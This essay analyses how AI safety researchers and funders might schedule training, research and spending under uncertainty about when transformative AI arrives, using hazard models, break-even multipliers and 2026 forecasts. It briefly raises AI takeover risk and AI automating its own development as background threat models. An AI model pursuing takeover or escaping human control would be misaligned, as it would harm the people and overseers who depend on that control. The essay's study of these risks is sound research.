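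The authors tentatively recommend that this group plan for dates like 2045, but they are unsure whether improvements will be easier to make by then. Researchers would understand the problems better and have more resources, but the AI safety community would probably have lost much of its access to the leading developers, especially if governments or Chinese companies had taken the lead. Today's models may also be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing. A later kind of AI might lack that advantage, which could raise the risk of takeover.

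### What makes early or late work more effective

AI safety researchers were asking which arrival dates to favour well before the current forecasts. In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* that his timelines were getting shorter, and he invited others to list the considerations. His first example was that AI safety might be more neglected if AI came soon. Oscar Delaney lists the main arguments on both sides in *What timelines to act on* (2026) and finds those for favouring early arrival slightly stronger.

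On neglect, Delaney adds that most of the world does not yet take a near-term explosion in AI capability seriously, so the few people who do have unusual influence. But this advantage shrinks as more people act on it. If Levin's weight of 3 came entirely from neglect, doubling the field's work on early arrival would cut the weight to 1.5 under the 1/x rule. Levin suspects that the field already divides its effort roughly in line with his weighted distribution. If so, the weight for one more person may be lower than he assumes.

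Nearsightedness is another reason to give more weight to early arrival. If AI arrives soon, people probably already know which companies, methods and political leaders will matter. Much of today's detailed planning would be useless if AI instead arrived through a new approach after a long slump in the field.

This is a good argument against researching the late case now, but not against training for it, because a graduate working in 2033 will be able to see the AI of 2033. The part of Levin's weight that comes from predictability therefore shouldn't count against the degree. If neglect and predictability contribute equally to the weight of 3, removing predictability leaves the square root of 3, or about 1.7, and the degree is still the worse choice. Adjusting for MacAskill's estimate of the value of the future lowers the weight to 1.1, which makes the degree slightly better, so Levin's conclusion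 is less secure than the gap between 3 and 1.2 suggests.

The overall level of risk can favour giving more weight to either early or late arrival. Delaney notes that people who think catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival. If early and late arrival are equally likely, with risks of 20% and 3% respectively, early arrival accounts for 87% of the total risk. People who think catastrophe is very likely may instead conclude that early arrival is nearly hopeless and that success is realistic only if AI takes longer.

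The S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's model accounts for both views because its slope is proportional to Q × (1 − Q), where Q is the chance of success.

| View | Chance of success, early arrival | Chance of success, late arrival | Where one more unit of preparedness helps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 97% | Early, by a factor of 5.5 |
| Pessimist | 2% | 20% | Late, by a factor of 8 |

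The optimist and the pessimist could have identical timelines and still need very different schedules. The table assumes that the curve is equally steep in both cases and that preparedness takes the same resources, which may be wrong. Even so, disagreement about risk can affect the schedule as much as disagreement about dates.

Late arrival, however, gives people and organisations time to grow. Forethought's note puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year, which would make it two to six times as large after eight years. But governments and other donors could also join in during that time, and they might take the best opportunities. Rule two already includes growth as the rate g, so the leverage weights should leave it out to avoid counting it twice.

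Many people in AI safety may also achieve more if AI comes later, because they are at the start of their careers and will be more senior by then. Delaney suggests that people already in influential jobs, such as staff at leading AI developers and people in key government posts, should focus more on very early arrival than high-school students should, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

Serial depth also favours some work aimed at late arrival, because some tasks with many ordered steps, such as certain international agreements, may succeed only if AI takes a long time to arrive. Someone well suited to such a project may have to start it now. Most other work for the late case can wait, which Delaney counts as a reason to focus on early arrival first.

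Politics especially matters for Levin's example. Delaney observes that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation may prefer to plan for later years. A student who finishes a degree in December 2028 would graduate a month before the next president takes office. If little federal policy work can succeed before then, that student's early weight could easily be below 1.2, although it could still be high for someone working inside an AI company.

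Delaney thinks people should perhaps focus on arrival dates around the 30th percentile of their distribution, though in theory they should consider every date. If this means that the midpoint of the leverage-weighted distribution should fall there, the earliest 30% of arrival dates must count about 2.3 times as much as the rest, since 0.3 × 2.3 is about 0.7. Levin's weights move the midpoint of decision importance even earlier, to about the 22nd percentile.

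A single percentile is a convenient guide for a community, but it doesn't show how kinds of work differ. A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a table with projects as rows, arrival periods as columns, and a rough rating of high, medium or low leverage in each cell. Someone very unsure of the date could look for projects that rate highly in every column, and a funder could see where leverage is high but funding is low.

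## Revising the schedule as years pass without arrival

A research schedule depends on the planner's current distribution over arrival dates. If five years pass without transformative AI, the planner has to drop the dates that have passed and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 100%. Two planners who started with the same median can then disagree widely, even if neither has learned anything else.

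### Five uneventful years

The table applies this to the five distributions with an eight-year median. The break-even multipliers are for a student with a 30-year career ahead who starts a five-year training programme today or five years from now.

| Form | Median further wait after 5 years | Chance of arrival in the next year: today | After 5 years | Break-even multiplier: today | After 5 years |
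|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.5 years | 6% | 9% | 2.12 | 3.36 |
| Lognormal | 7.1 years | 2% | 10% | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| Constant hazard | 8 years | 8% | 8% | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Heavy-tailed | 13 years | 11% | 7% | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Two-peaked | 16 years | 0% | 0% | 1.50 | 1.45 |

If five years pass without arrival, a planner who assumed a uniform distribution should become more urgent, while one who assumed a heavy-tailed distribution can be more patient. Under a constant hazard, the distribution of remaining time stays the same, so the median date moves one year later each year. A forecaster can therefore keep pushing back the predicted date while applying the same model consistently.

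The lognormal planner's median wait falls to about 6.8 years around year 3, then lengthens, and is back above eight years soon after year 9. At year 5 she expects AI sooner than she did at the start, yet training looks slightly better to her. This is because AI is now more likely to arrive during the years she would spend training, so she loses less expected work by training, while the expected years after training hardly change.

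Under real forecasts, the near-term chance of transformative AI can also rise and then fall as years pass without it. In his Forethought essay, Ord reads Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of early 2026 as a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. If the current term ended without it, the chance for the next term would be 35/72, or 49%. If that term also passed without it, the chance for the following one would be 13/37, or 35%. Someone who held this forecast and learned nothing else would act with more urgency from January 2029 and more patience from January 2033.

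### Why survival alone is no reason to change an optimal plan

It is tempting to conclude that the planner should tear up her schedule each time her median moves. If the schedule was optimal to begin with, she shouldn't. Every step planned for year 5 takes effect only if AI has not arrived by year 5, so the original calculation already assumed that it hadn't. In symbols:

value today of everything planned after year s = S(s) × value of the same plan as seen from year s, if AI has not arrived

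S(s), the survival probability at s, multiplies the value of every option for the later years equally, so it cannot change which one is best. This is a case of Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. The same result is easier to see from the hazard rate, which is already conditional on survival, so the hazard for year 7 is the same whether she calculates it today or on the first day of year 7.

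Under rule two, the uniform planner whose resources grow 10% a year decides at the start to hold everything until year 6. By then, her median wait has dropped from eight years to five, but she still spends on the date she first chose because the hazard has just reached 10%, as she knew it would.

Recalculating after years without arrival doesn't change a gradual spending schedule either. If each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit, the best schedule under the uniform distribution spends 12% of the fund in the first year and 17% of what is left in the sixth. A planner who recalculated at the end of year 5, with 11 possible arrival years remaining, would also get 17%.

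One habit that breaks this consistency is moving the final date. Under the heavy-tailed form, a planner who stops her calculation at year 30 should spend 6.9% of the remaining fund in year 6. If she instead looks 30 years ahead each time she recalculates, she will spend 6.2% that year and keep postponing spending in later years.

The other mistake is restarting the clock. Suppose the heavy-tailed planner expects to choose in year 5 between a project that pays off immediately and one that takes five more years but does 50% more good. Today she prefers the slower project. If AI hasn't arrived by year 5, that project has a 13/18 chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 1.5 × 13/18, or 1.08 times that of the quick project. But if she reaches year 5 and treats her original curve as if it began that day, the chance drops to 8/13 and the relative value to 0.92, so she switches to the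 quick project. Psychologists observe this kind of reversal in people who discount future rewards hyperbolically. Her original curve doesn't justify the switch, because its hazard falls from 12.5% a year to 7.7% by year 5.

### Rules of thumb that drift

Simple rules do not always have this consistency. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* advises donors to recalculate before each donation, because the distribution changes as time passes without AI arriving. In its example, a donor thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten, and the first year's donation is the average of 1/5 and 1/10 of the original fund, or 15%. A year later the dates are four and nine years away and still equally likely, so the donor has learned nothing about which is right. But the donation is now the average of 1/4 and 1/9 of the remaining 85%, or 15.3% of the original fund.

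| Year | Keeping the first plan | Recalculating every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 15% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 15% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 15% | 21.3% |
| 6 to 10, each year | 5% | 3.0% |

The first plan in effect splits the fund into two pots of 50, one to last five years and the other ten. After a year they hold 40 and 45. When the donor recalculates, the pots are combined and split evenly again, which moves 2.5 from the slow pot to the fast one. A similar transfer happens every year until the fifth. As a result, the donor gives away 85% of the fund in five years instead of the 75% in the first plan.

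The drift is expensive under the common assumption that each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit. The best schedule then spends 13.3% of the budget a year for five years and 6.7% a year after that. Keeping the first plan does as much good as the best schedule would with 2% less money, and recalculating every year does as much good as it would with 10% less.

Under a constant hazard with an eight-year median, the same habit raises five-year giving from 63% of the fund to about 77%, even though the donor's estimate of the remaining wait never changes. Dickens is right that donors should take in new information, but they can do so without this drift if they keep a separate pot for each possible arrival date and move money between pots only when something other than the passing of time changes the odds.

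### Evidence that does justify a revision

A year in which AI does not arrive usually provides far more evidence than the non-arrival alone. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, for example, systematically check events against the predictions in *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and by August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

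New evidence about AI progress can easily outweigh the effect of time passing without arrival. Three months without arrival move the median date three months later under a constant hazard and six months later under the heavy-tailed form. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covered about three months, in which Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved more than a year earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, even though none had arrived. A funder who shared his view had good reason to speed up her schedule, because the hazard rates for 2027 and 2028 were now higher than those in her plan.

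Forecasters who use the heavy-tailed form can also count the same evidence twice by lowering its hazard further after five years "because nothing has happened". The hazard in this form already falls with each year that passes without AI.

### Work that can wait

Preparations for early AI arrival have to happen now, while preparations for late arrival can wait. This suggests doing all the work for early arrival first and turning to late arrival only if the early years pass without AI arriving.

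Delaney thinks it is easier to switch from a plan for early arrival to one for late arrival than the other way round, because late arrival leaves time to make a new plan. But he adds that some plans for late arrival, such as building a community, need years of sequential work and "cannot be speedrun at the end".

Work that takes d years and has to be ready by year L must start by year L − d. In the two-peaked example, the late peak begins at year 11, so a three-year study that matters only if AI arrives in the late peak can start as late as year 8. Postponing it until then does no harm, and it avoids wasted work in the half of cases where AI arrives by year 5.

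A ten-year project would have to start by year 1. If the planner starts it after five years without AI arriving, instead of today, it finishes in year 15 rather than year 10, which is too late if AI arrives between those years. The delay removes 20% of the project's chance of finishing in time under the two-peaked form, 22% under the heavy-tailed form, about 35% under the constant-hazard and lognormal forms, and 83% under the uniform form.

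Even so, postponing a long project can be reasonable. Under the two-peaked form, a ten-year project has a 50% chance of finishing in time if it starts today, and an 80% chance if it starts at year 5, given that AI has not arrived by then. Waiting avoids many attempts that would not finish in time and frees five years for other work. Unlike with the short study, though, waiting also brings a loss that the planner must weigh against these benefits.

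Growth makes waiting more harmful. If a field grows 10% a year once recruitment begins, starting five years later leaves it 38% smaller at every later date. Ord gives two examples of how long such growth can take. He and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to effective charities, in 2009, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Money could perhaps have sped up both, but probably not enough to achieve either in two years.

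Forethought's note on leverage also rejects the idea that all work for late arrival "can be costlessly deferred". Its examples of work that needs an early start include outreach to high-school and college students, and support for political candidates in state or junior national offices, who may later win more influential ones. Students need time to finish their degrees and candidates need time to move up from junior offices, and later support cannot replace that time.

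Postponing also assumes that the planner will have as much influence later as she does now. Ord warns that if many years pass without a transformation, people may regard concern about AI risk as discredited. He expects some of this in 2027, because many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. A planner who intends to approach officials in the 2030s has a reason to start building those relationships earlier, and to avoid making them depend on a predicted date being right.

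The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for short research projects on the AI of the 2030s, because researchers will understand that AI better by then. It is weak for training researchers, building institutions, and research with many steps that must be done in order.

### Advance warning

Planners who wait for a clear sign that AI is close before acting may get it too late. Ord doubts that the uncertainty will clear up before events are under way, when only "knee-jerk responses" will be possible. A shorter, more limited warning could still be useful, particularly to someone with money ready to spend.

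Cook and Corlouer guessed that a "fire alarm" would last about six months, with a 90% interval from one month to two years. They based this on how far a less cautious developer might trail a leading one that had built AGI but was holding it back for safety reasons. They expected that funders could spend only about 10% of their money in that time, with an interval from 1% to 50%, because some of it would be tied up in investments, transfers take time, and funders might not be sure the alarm was real.

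In the simple timing model, a warning favours saving. Without one, money still in the bank when AI arrives is worthless. With one, the funder can spend a share f of it, and each dollar does k times as much good as a dollar spent earlier. If returns are constant and research never goes stale, rule two becomes:

hold while g > h × (1 − f × k)

With a hazard rate of 10% a year and no warning, a funder does better to hold her money if it grows by more than 10% a year. If she can spend a tenth of it during a warning, and that money is as effective as money spent earlier, the threshold falls only to 9%. If she can spend half of it and it is twice as effective, the threshold falls to zero and she should save everything for the warning.

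In Cook and Corlouer's model, by contrast, the alarm made it best to spend faster beforehand, partly because they assumed that money would buy very little once the alarm began. They expected panic, secrecy and developers wary of outsiders, so they gave research spending an exponent of 0.05 and influence spending one of 0.1. Doubling spending during the alarm therefore raises research output by only 3.5% and the growth of influence by 7%. They also assumed that work during the alarm builds on existing research and influence. Doubling either one raises the corresponding output by 23%, so a funder in this model prepares for the alarm mainly by doing a lot of research beforehand.

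The S-shaped success curve probably contributes too. Suppose the chance of success is 10% and the problem is of medium difficulty, so one more unit of preparedness adds 0.9 percentage points. If last-minute work will add five units, that moves the funder to a steeper part of the curve, where a unit bought earlier adds 1.3 points. If the chance of success is already 80%, the same five units reduce an earlier unit's contribution from 1.6 points to 1.1. A warning should therefore encourage early spending more when success is otherwise unlikely.

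Better spending opportunities after the alarm could reverse the effect. That may be why Cook expected the alarm to lower early spending in his later runs, where spending had the same returns after the alarm as before it. In those runs, doubling research spending during the alarm would raise output by 23% instead of 3.5%, which makes saving more attractive. Cook did not report a run without the alarm for comparison. After Trammell raised an objection about units, Cook also called the alarm's implementation "subtly problematic", and he says he has not computed corrected results. The published runs are therefore weak evidence that a warning should speed up spending.

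Much of the disagreement between MacAskill and his critics over saving until AI is improving itself is also about the value of k. AI workers for hire could push k well above 1. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* describes donors whose wealth is tied up in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If they all become able to give at about the same time, k could fall below 1.

Even a reliable warning would do little for slow projects. Six months' warning is enough time to buy more computing power or hire researchers who are already trained, but a funder who wants twice as many trained researchers by then has to start years before the warning.

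## What the forecasts of 2026 imply for schedules

Anyone who has to start years before a warning must rely on forecasts. Applying rule one, the test of whether training is worthwhile, requires more than a median date, and several forecasters in 2026 gave other dates too.

| Forecast | What counts as arrival | Median | Arrival within 3 years | No arrival within 5 years | No arrival within 15 years | Break-even multiplier |
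|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, March | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 31% | 46% | 19% | 1.8 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, reported in June | Full automation of AI research and development | March 2031 | 32% | 50% | Not stated | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| Toby Ord, March | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 10% | 80% | 46% | 1.4 |
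| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Late 2050s | 5% | 92% | 75% | 1.3 |

The multipliers assume five years of training and a 30-year career. They are new calculations that interpolate between each forecaster's stated dates, counting from March 2026, so they are approximate.

The figures for Kokotajlo and Ord come from Ord's essay for Forethought. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. The panel's median is later than the 2050 date quoted earlier because it now includes the 20% chance that the experts do not agree this century.

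Some of the spread between forecasts comes from their different definitions. Companies could automate AI research before civilisation changes much, while a panel could take years to agree that AGI exists.

In *Timelines to what?*, Levin gives only two dates for Greenblatt, a 25% chance by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. The break-even multiplier is 1.7 if the rest of Greenblatt's distribution looks like Kokotajlo's, and 2.1 if the hazard stays constant after the median. Ord's essay reproduces a graph of Metaculus's average forecast for AGI, which fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over a five-year period, but the average doesn't show the shape of the tail either.

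### Why an eight-year gap matters so little

Kokotajlo's median is eight years earlier than Ord's. If each planned for his median date, Kokotajlo would reject any five-year training programme, because AI would arrive in year 4, while Ord would accept one that made someone at least 1.7 times as productive. If they used their full distributions, Kokotajlo would require a multiplier of at least 1.8 and Ord at least 1.4, so both would accept a programme that doubles productivity.

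They come out this close because early arrival makes the training useless but also cuts short the work of someone who skipped it. That person can expect to work 3.6 of the first five years under Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 under Ord's. Training helps only if AI takes longer than five years, and in those cases the two forecasts differ less. A student who finishes before AI arrives can expect about 10 more working years under Kokotajlo's forecast and 14.5 under Ord's.

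The required multiplier is never below 1.2, even for a student who is certain that AI is more than 30 years away, because the student gives up 5 of 30 years.

Kokotajlo's right tail does much of the work here. A constant hazard with a four-year median would raise his multiplier from 1.8 to 2.4.

The August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues show how much the tail can matter. They concern the automated coder, an earlier milestone than transformative AI, and assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If useful work ended when that milestone arrived, the multipliers would be:

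| Forecaster | Median | 90th percentile | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | April 2030 | About 14 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2050 | 1.7 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | October 2070 | 1.5 |

Lifland's median was less than three and a half years away, but his multiplier is close to Ord's. Halstead's median was 14 months later than Kokotajlo's, but his multiplier is an eighth as large. Kokotajlo's multiplier comes from a fitted lognormal and is very sensitive to what happens after 2030. Safety research would probably remain useful for some time after coding was automated, so none of the three should use these numbers to choose a career.

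### The case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should have a distribution about as wide as his. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to be confident that they see the matter more clearly than equally capable people who disagree, and Ord points out that this is true only about half the time.

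Ord's second reason is that the experts' own distributions are wide. He compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra of when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord says averaging the three would be a reasonable approach. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

Averaging Kokotajlo's and Ord's March forecasts with equal weight gives a median in late 2033 and a multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier is a little below the midpoint of their separate multipliers because most of the expected working time after year 5 comes from Ord's forecast.

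There is a good argument for keeping the distribution broad, but it doesn't determine where the centre should be. Todd found that the public, superforecasters and AI experts had all underestimated recent progress. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. If most forecasters have been wrong in the same direction, averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error. Todd's evidence is therefore a reason to shift a broad distribution earlier without making it much narrower.

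### The evidence of November

Many forecasters shortened their AI timelines in November, mostly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

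Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their simpler extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

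Outsiders can't check the main evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed the findings but later became less comfortable with them. He argues that Anthropic has probably also increased the computing power it uses for experiments, since faster researchers can use more of it. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling that computing power relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

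He also doubts informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported speed-ups of up to 12-fold. When OpenAI asked its researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the company's newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast with the newest AI. But the OpenAI question compares new AI with older AI, so it understates the gain over working with no AI.

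For a planner, Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect late arrival often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think it will take much longer to match experts in other fields because the data are hard to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on matching experts in those fields.

Benchmark results support the same conclusion as the Anthropic report. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were rapidly improving at abilities relevant to AI research, and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's time horizons come from benchmarks and that real work is messier. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolated benchmark horizons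 are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on time horizons, but less so for the November update, whose biggest single source was METR's estimate of Anthropic's actual progress.

Some people accept the evidence but are more cautious than Lifland and his co-authors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, whose doubts about early arrival were part of the argument for two peaks, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

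### What a 35–65% chance before 2028 does to training

The November update gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. To apply rule one, a planner also needs a forecast of when it will arrive if it doesn't come by then. The table uses two such forecasts. In the first, the remaining probability follows Kokotajlo's March forecast. In the second, the hazard is 30% a year from January 2028, so half of the remaining probability falls before spring 2030.

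| Chance of arrival before 2028 | Multiplier if the rest follows the March forecast | Multiplier if the rest has a 30% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 65% | 1.9 | 5.3 |

Almost doubling the chance of arrival before 2028 barely changes the multiplier. If AI arrives within 14 months, a student who starts training achieves nothing, and one who starts working achieves only a few months' worth of work. The multiplier depends far more on the probability of arrival in the years after 2028. Tadepalli's objection matters here because a slow step from automated AI research to AI that can do everything else would put more probability on those years.

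A planner unsure whether to use Ord's forecast or the harsher November case, which has even odds of arrival before 2028, can again average the two. Equal weights lower the multiplier from 4.8 to 1.5. Being 50% confident in a long tail is enough to justify most of the training that Ord's forecast alone would justify.

The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. This makes sense for estimating what is technically possible, but a student choosing a career needs to include the chance of a slowdown. In the harsher case, a 20% chance that governments or companies delay arrival until year 10 would alone lower the multiplier from 4.8 to 2.8. Lifland and his co-authors want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If people working for a pause succeed, they will also make other people's slow projects more valuable.

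### Adding weight to early arrival

These multipliers assume that a month of work is equally useful whenever AI arrives. Levin's leverage weights instead give arrival before 2029 three times the weight of arrival in 2029–2036, and arrival after 2036 a third of it. The table applies these weights to the March forecasts in two steps.

| Forecast | No weights | Triple weight before 2029 | Also one-third weight after 2036 |
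|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Ord | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The extra weight on early arrival has little effect by itself. If AI arrives before 2029, someone who starts work immediately has only about 1.3 years on average, so even tripling the value of that time adds little to the value of a 30-year career. The lower weight on late arrival matters more, because most of the benefit of training comes when AI arrives late. For a student who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast, the value of a doctorate therefore depends most on how much one person will be able to achieve in the 2040s.

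The weights also pull the two forecasters apart. A programme that doubles productivity is still worthwhile under Ord's forecast but no longer under Kokotajlo's.

For people who can already do direct work, the share of probability in the first few years is a better guide than the break-even multiplier. In the earlier calculation with a three-year cut-off, direct work for early arrival beat direct work for late arrival if more than 25% of the ten-year probability fell in the first three years, and it beat growth work if more than 59% did. That share is 23% in Ord's March forecast and 42% in Kokotajlo's. With the November figures it is between 65% and 83%, even if everything after 2027 follows Kokotajlo's older forecast.

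On those figures, an experienced researcher should concentrate on direct work now, while a student may still be right to train. The advice differs because the 59% threshold reflects how few people will have worked on the problem if AI arrives early, which matters most to someone who can contribute this year. The thresholds don't hold if the necessary work takes longer than the time available, and Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027.

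One proposed test rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. Taken literally, the first criterion would rule out every doctorate, which is too strict for an individual. It is more reasonable for an organisation, which can have some people test current models while others are still in training.

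### How the field divides its work now

Ord wants the world at large to prepare more for AI arriving early. He compares a government minister who picks a comfortable date to a mayor who acts as if a nearby volcano won't erupt next year, when there is a 20% chance it will. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that need five years or more.

Ord's advice goes beyond starting slow projects. By 2035, China may have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls, unemployment may be above 10%, and voters may hold strong views about AI. He therefore recommends being more open to policies that could not pass today and less attached to plans built around today's companies and leaders. He also thinks people should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is currently in charge.

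Ord worries about slow projects, while Levin suspects that the field's mix is already about right. Which view is correct depends on how much effort the field devotes to such projects. A five-year project that starts at the end of 2026 can affect only decisions made after 2031, which still have about 38% of the weight in Levin's distribution. Levin is right if the field devotes a third of its effort to projects this long, but Ord is right if it devotes only a tenth.

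Neither Ord nor Levin has a figure for how the field divides its work between short and long timelines. Ord says it is hard to know the full portfolio, and his main evidence is that he sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than for work on long ones. Appeals are a poor measure of what people do, since most people in a field could be finishing degrees even if they constantly heard about 2027. Levin doesn't cite a count of people, projects or money either. The internal survey behind his weights collected opinions about leverage, so it doesn't show how anyone spends their time.

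A reader of Ord's essay disputed even the claim that the community is well prepared for early arrival. The reader thought there was too much work on solving alignment and too little on slowing AI down. Research on other problems often assumes there will be years to act on it, and the reader had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if AI came soon. On this view, a study of today's models can look like preparation for early arrival but still be useless if its findings need a decade of follow-up.

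It would therefore be useful for funders to record, for every grant, how long the project needs before it lowers risk. They could do this without asking anyone's timeline. The measure would be imperfect, since a study of current models can also train junior researchers, but it would test Ord's claim directly.

The right share of effort for slow projects has probably fallen since Levin wrote in June. Suppose the November evidence doubles the importance of decisions made before 2029, from 15% of the total to 30%, and the later periods shrink in proportion. With the same leverage weights, decisions after 2031 would have about 24% of the weight instead of 38%. A field that puts a tenth of its effort into five-year projects would still be doing too few, but one that puts in a third would now be doing too many.
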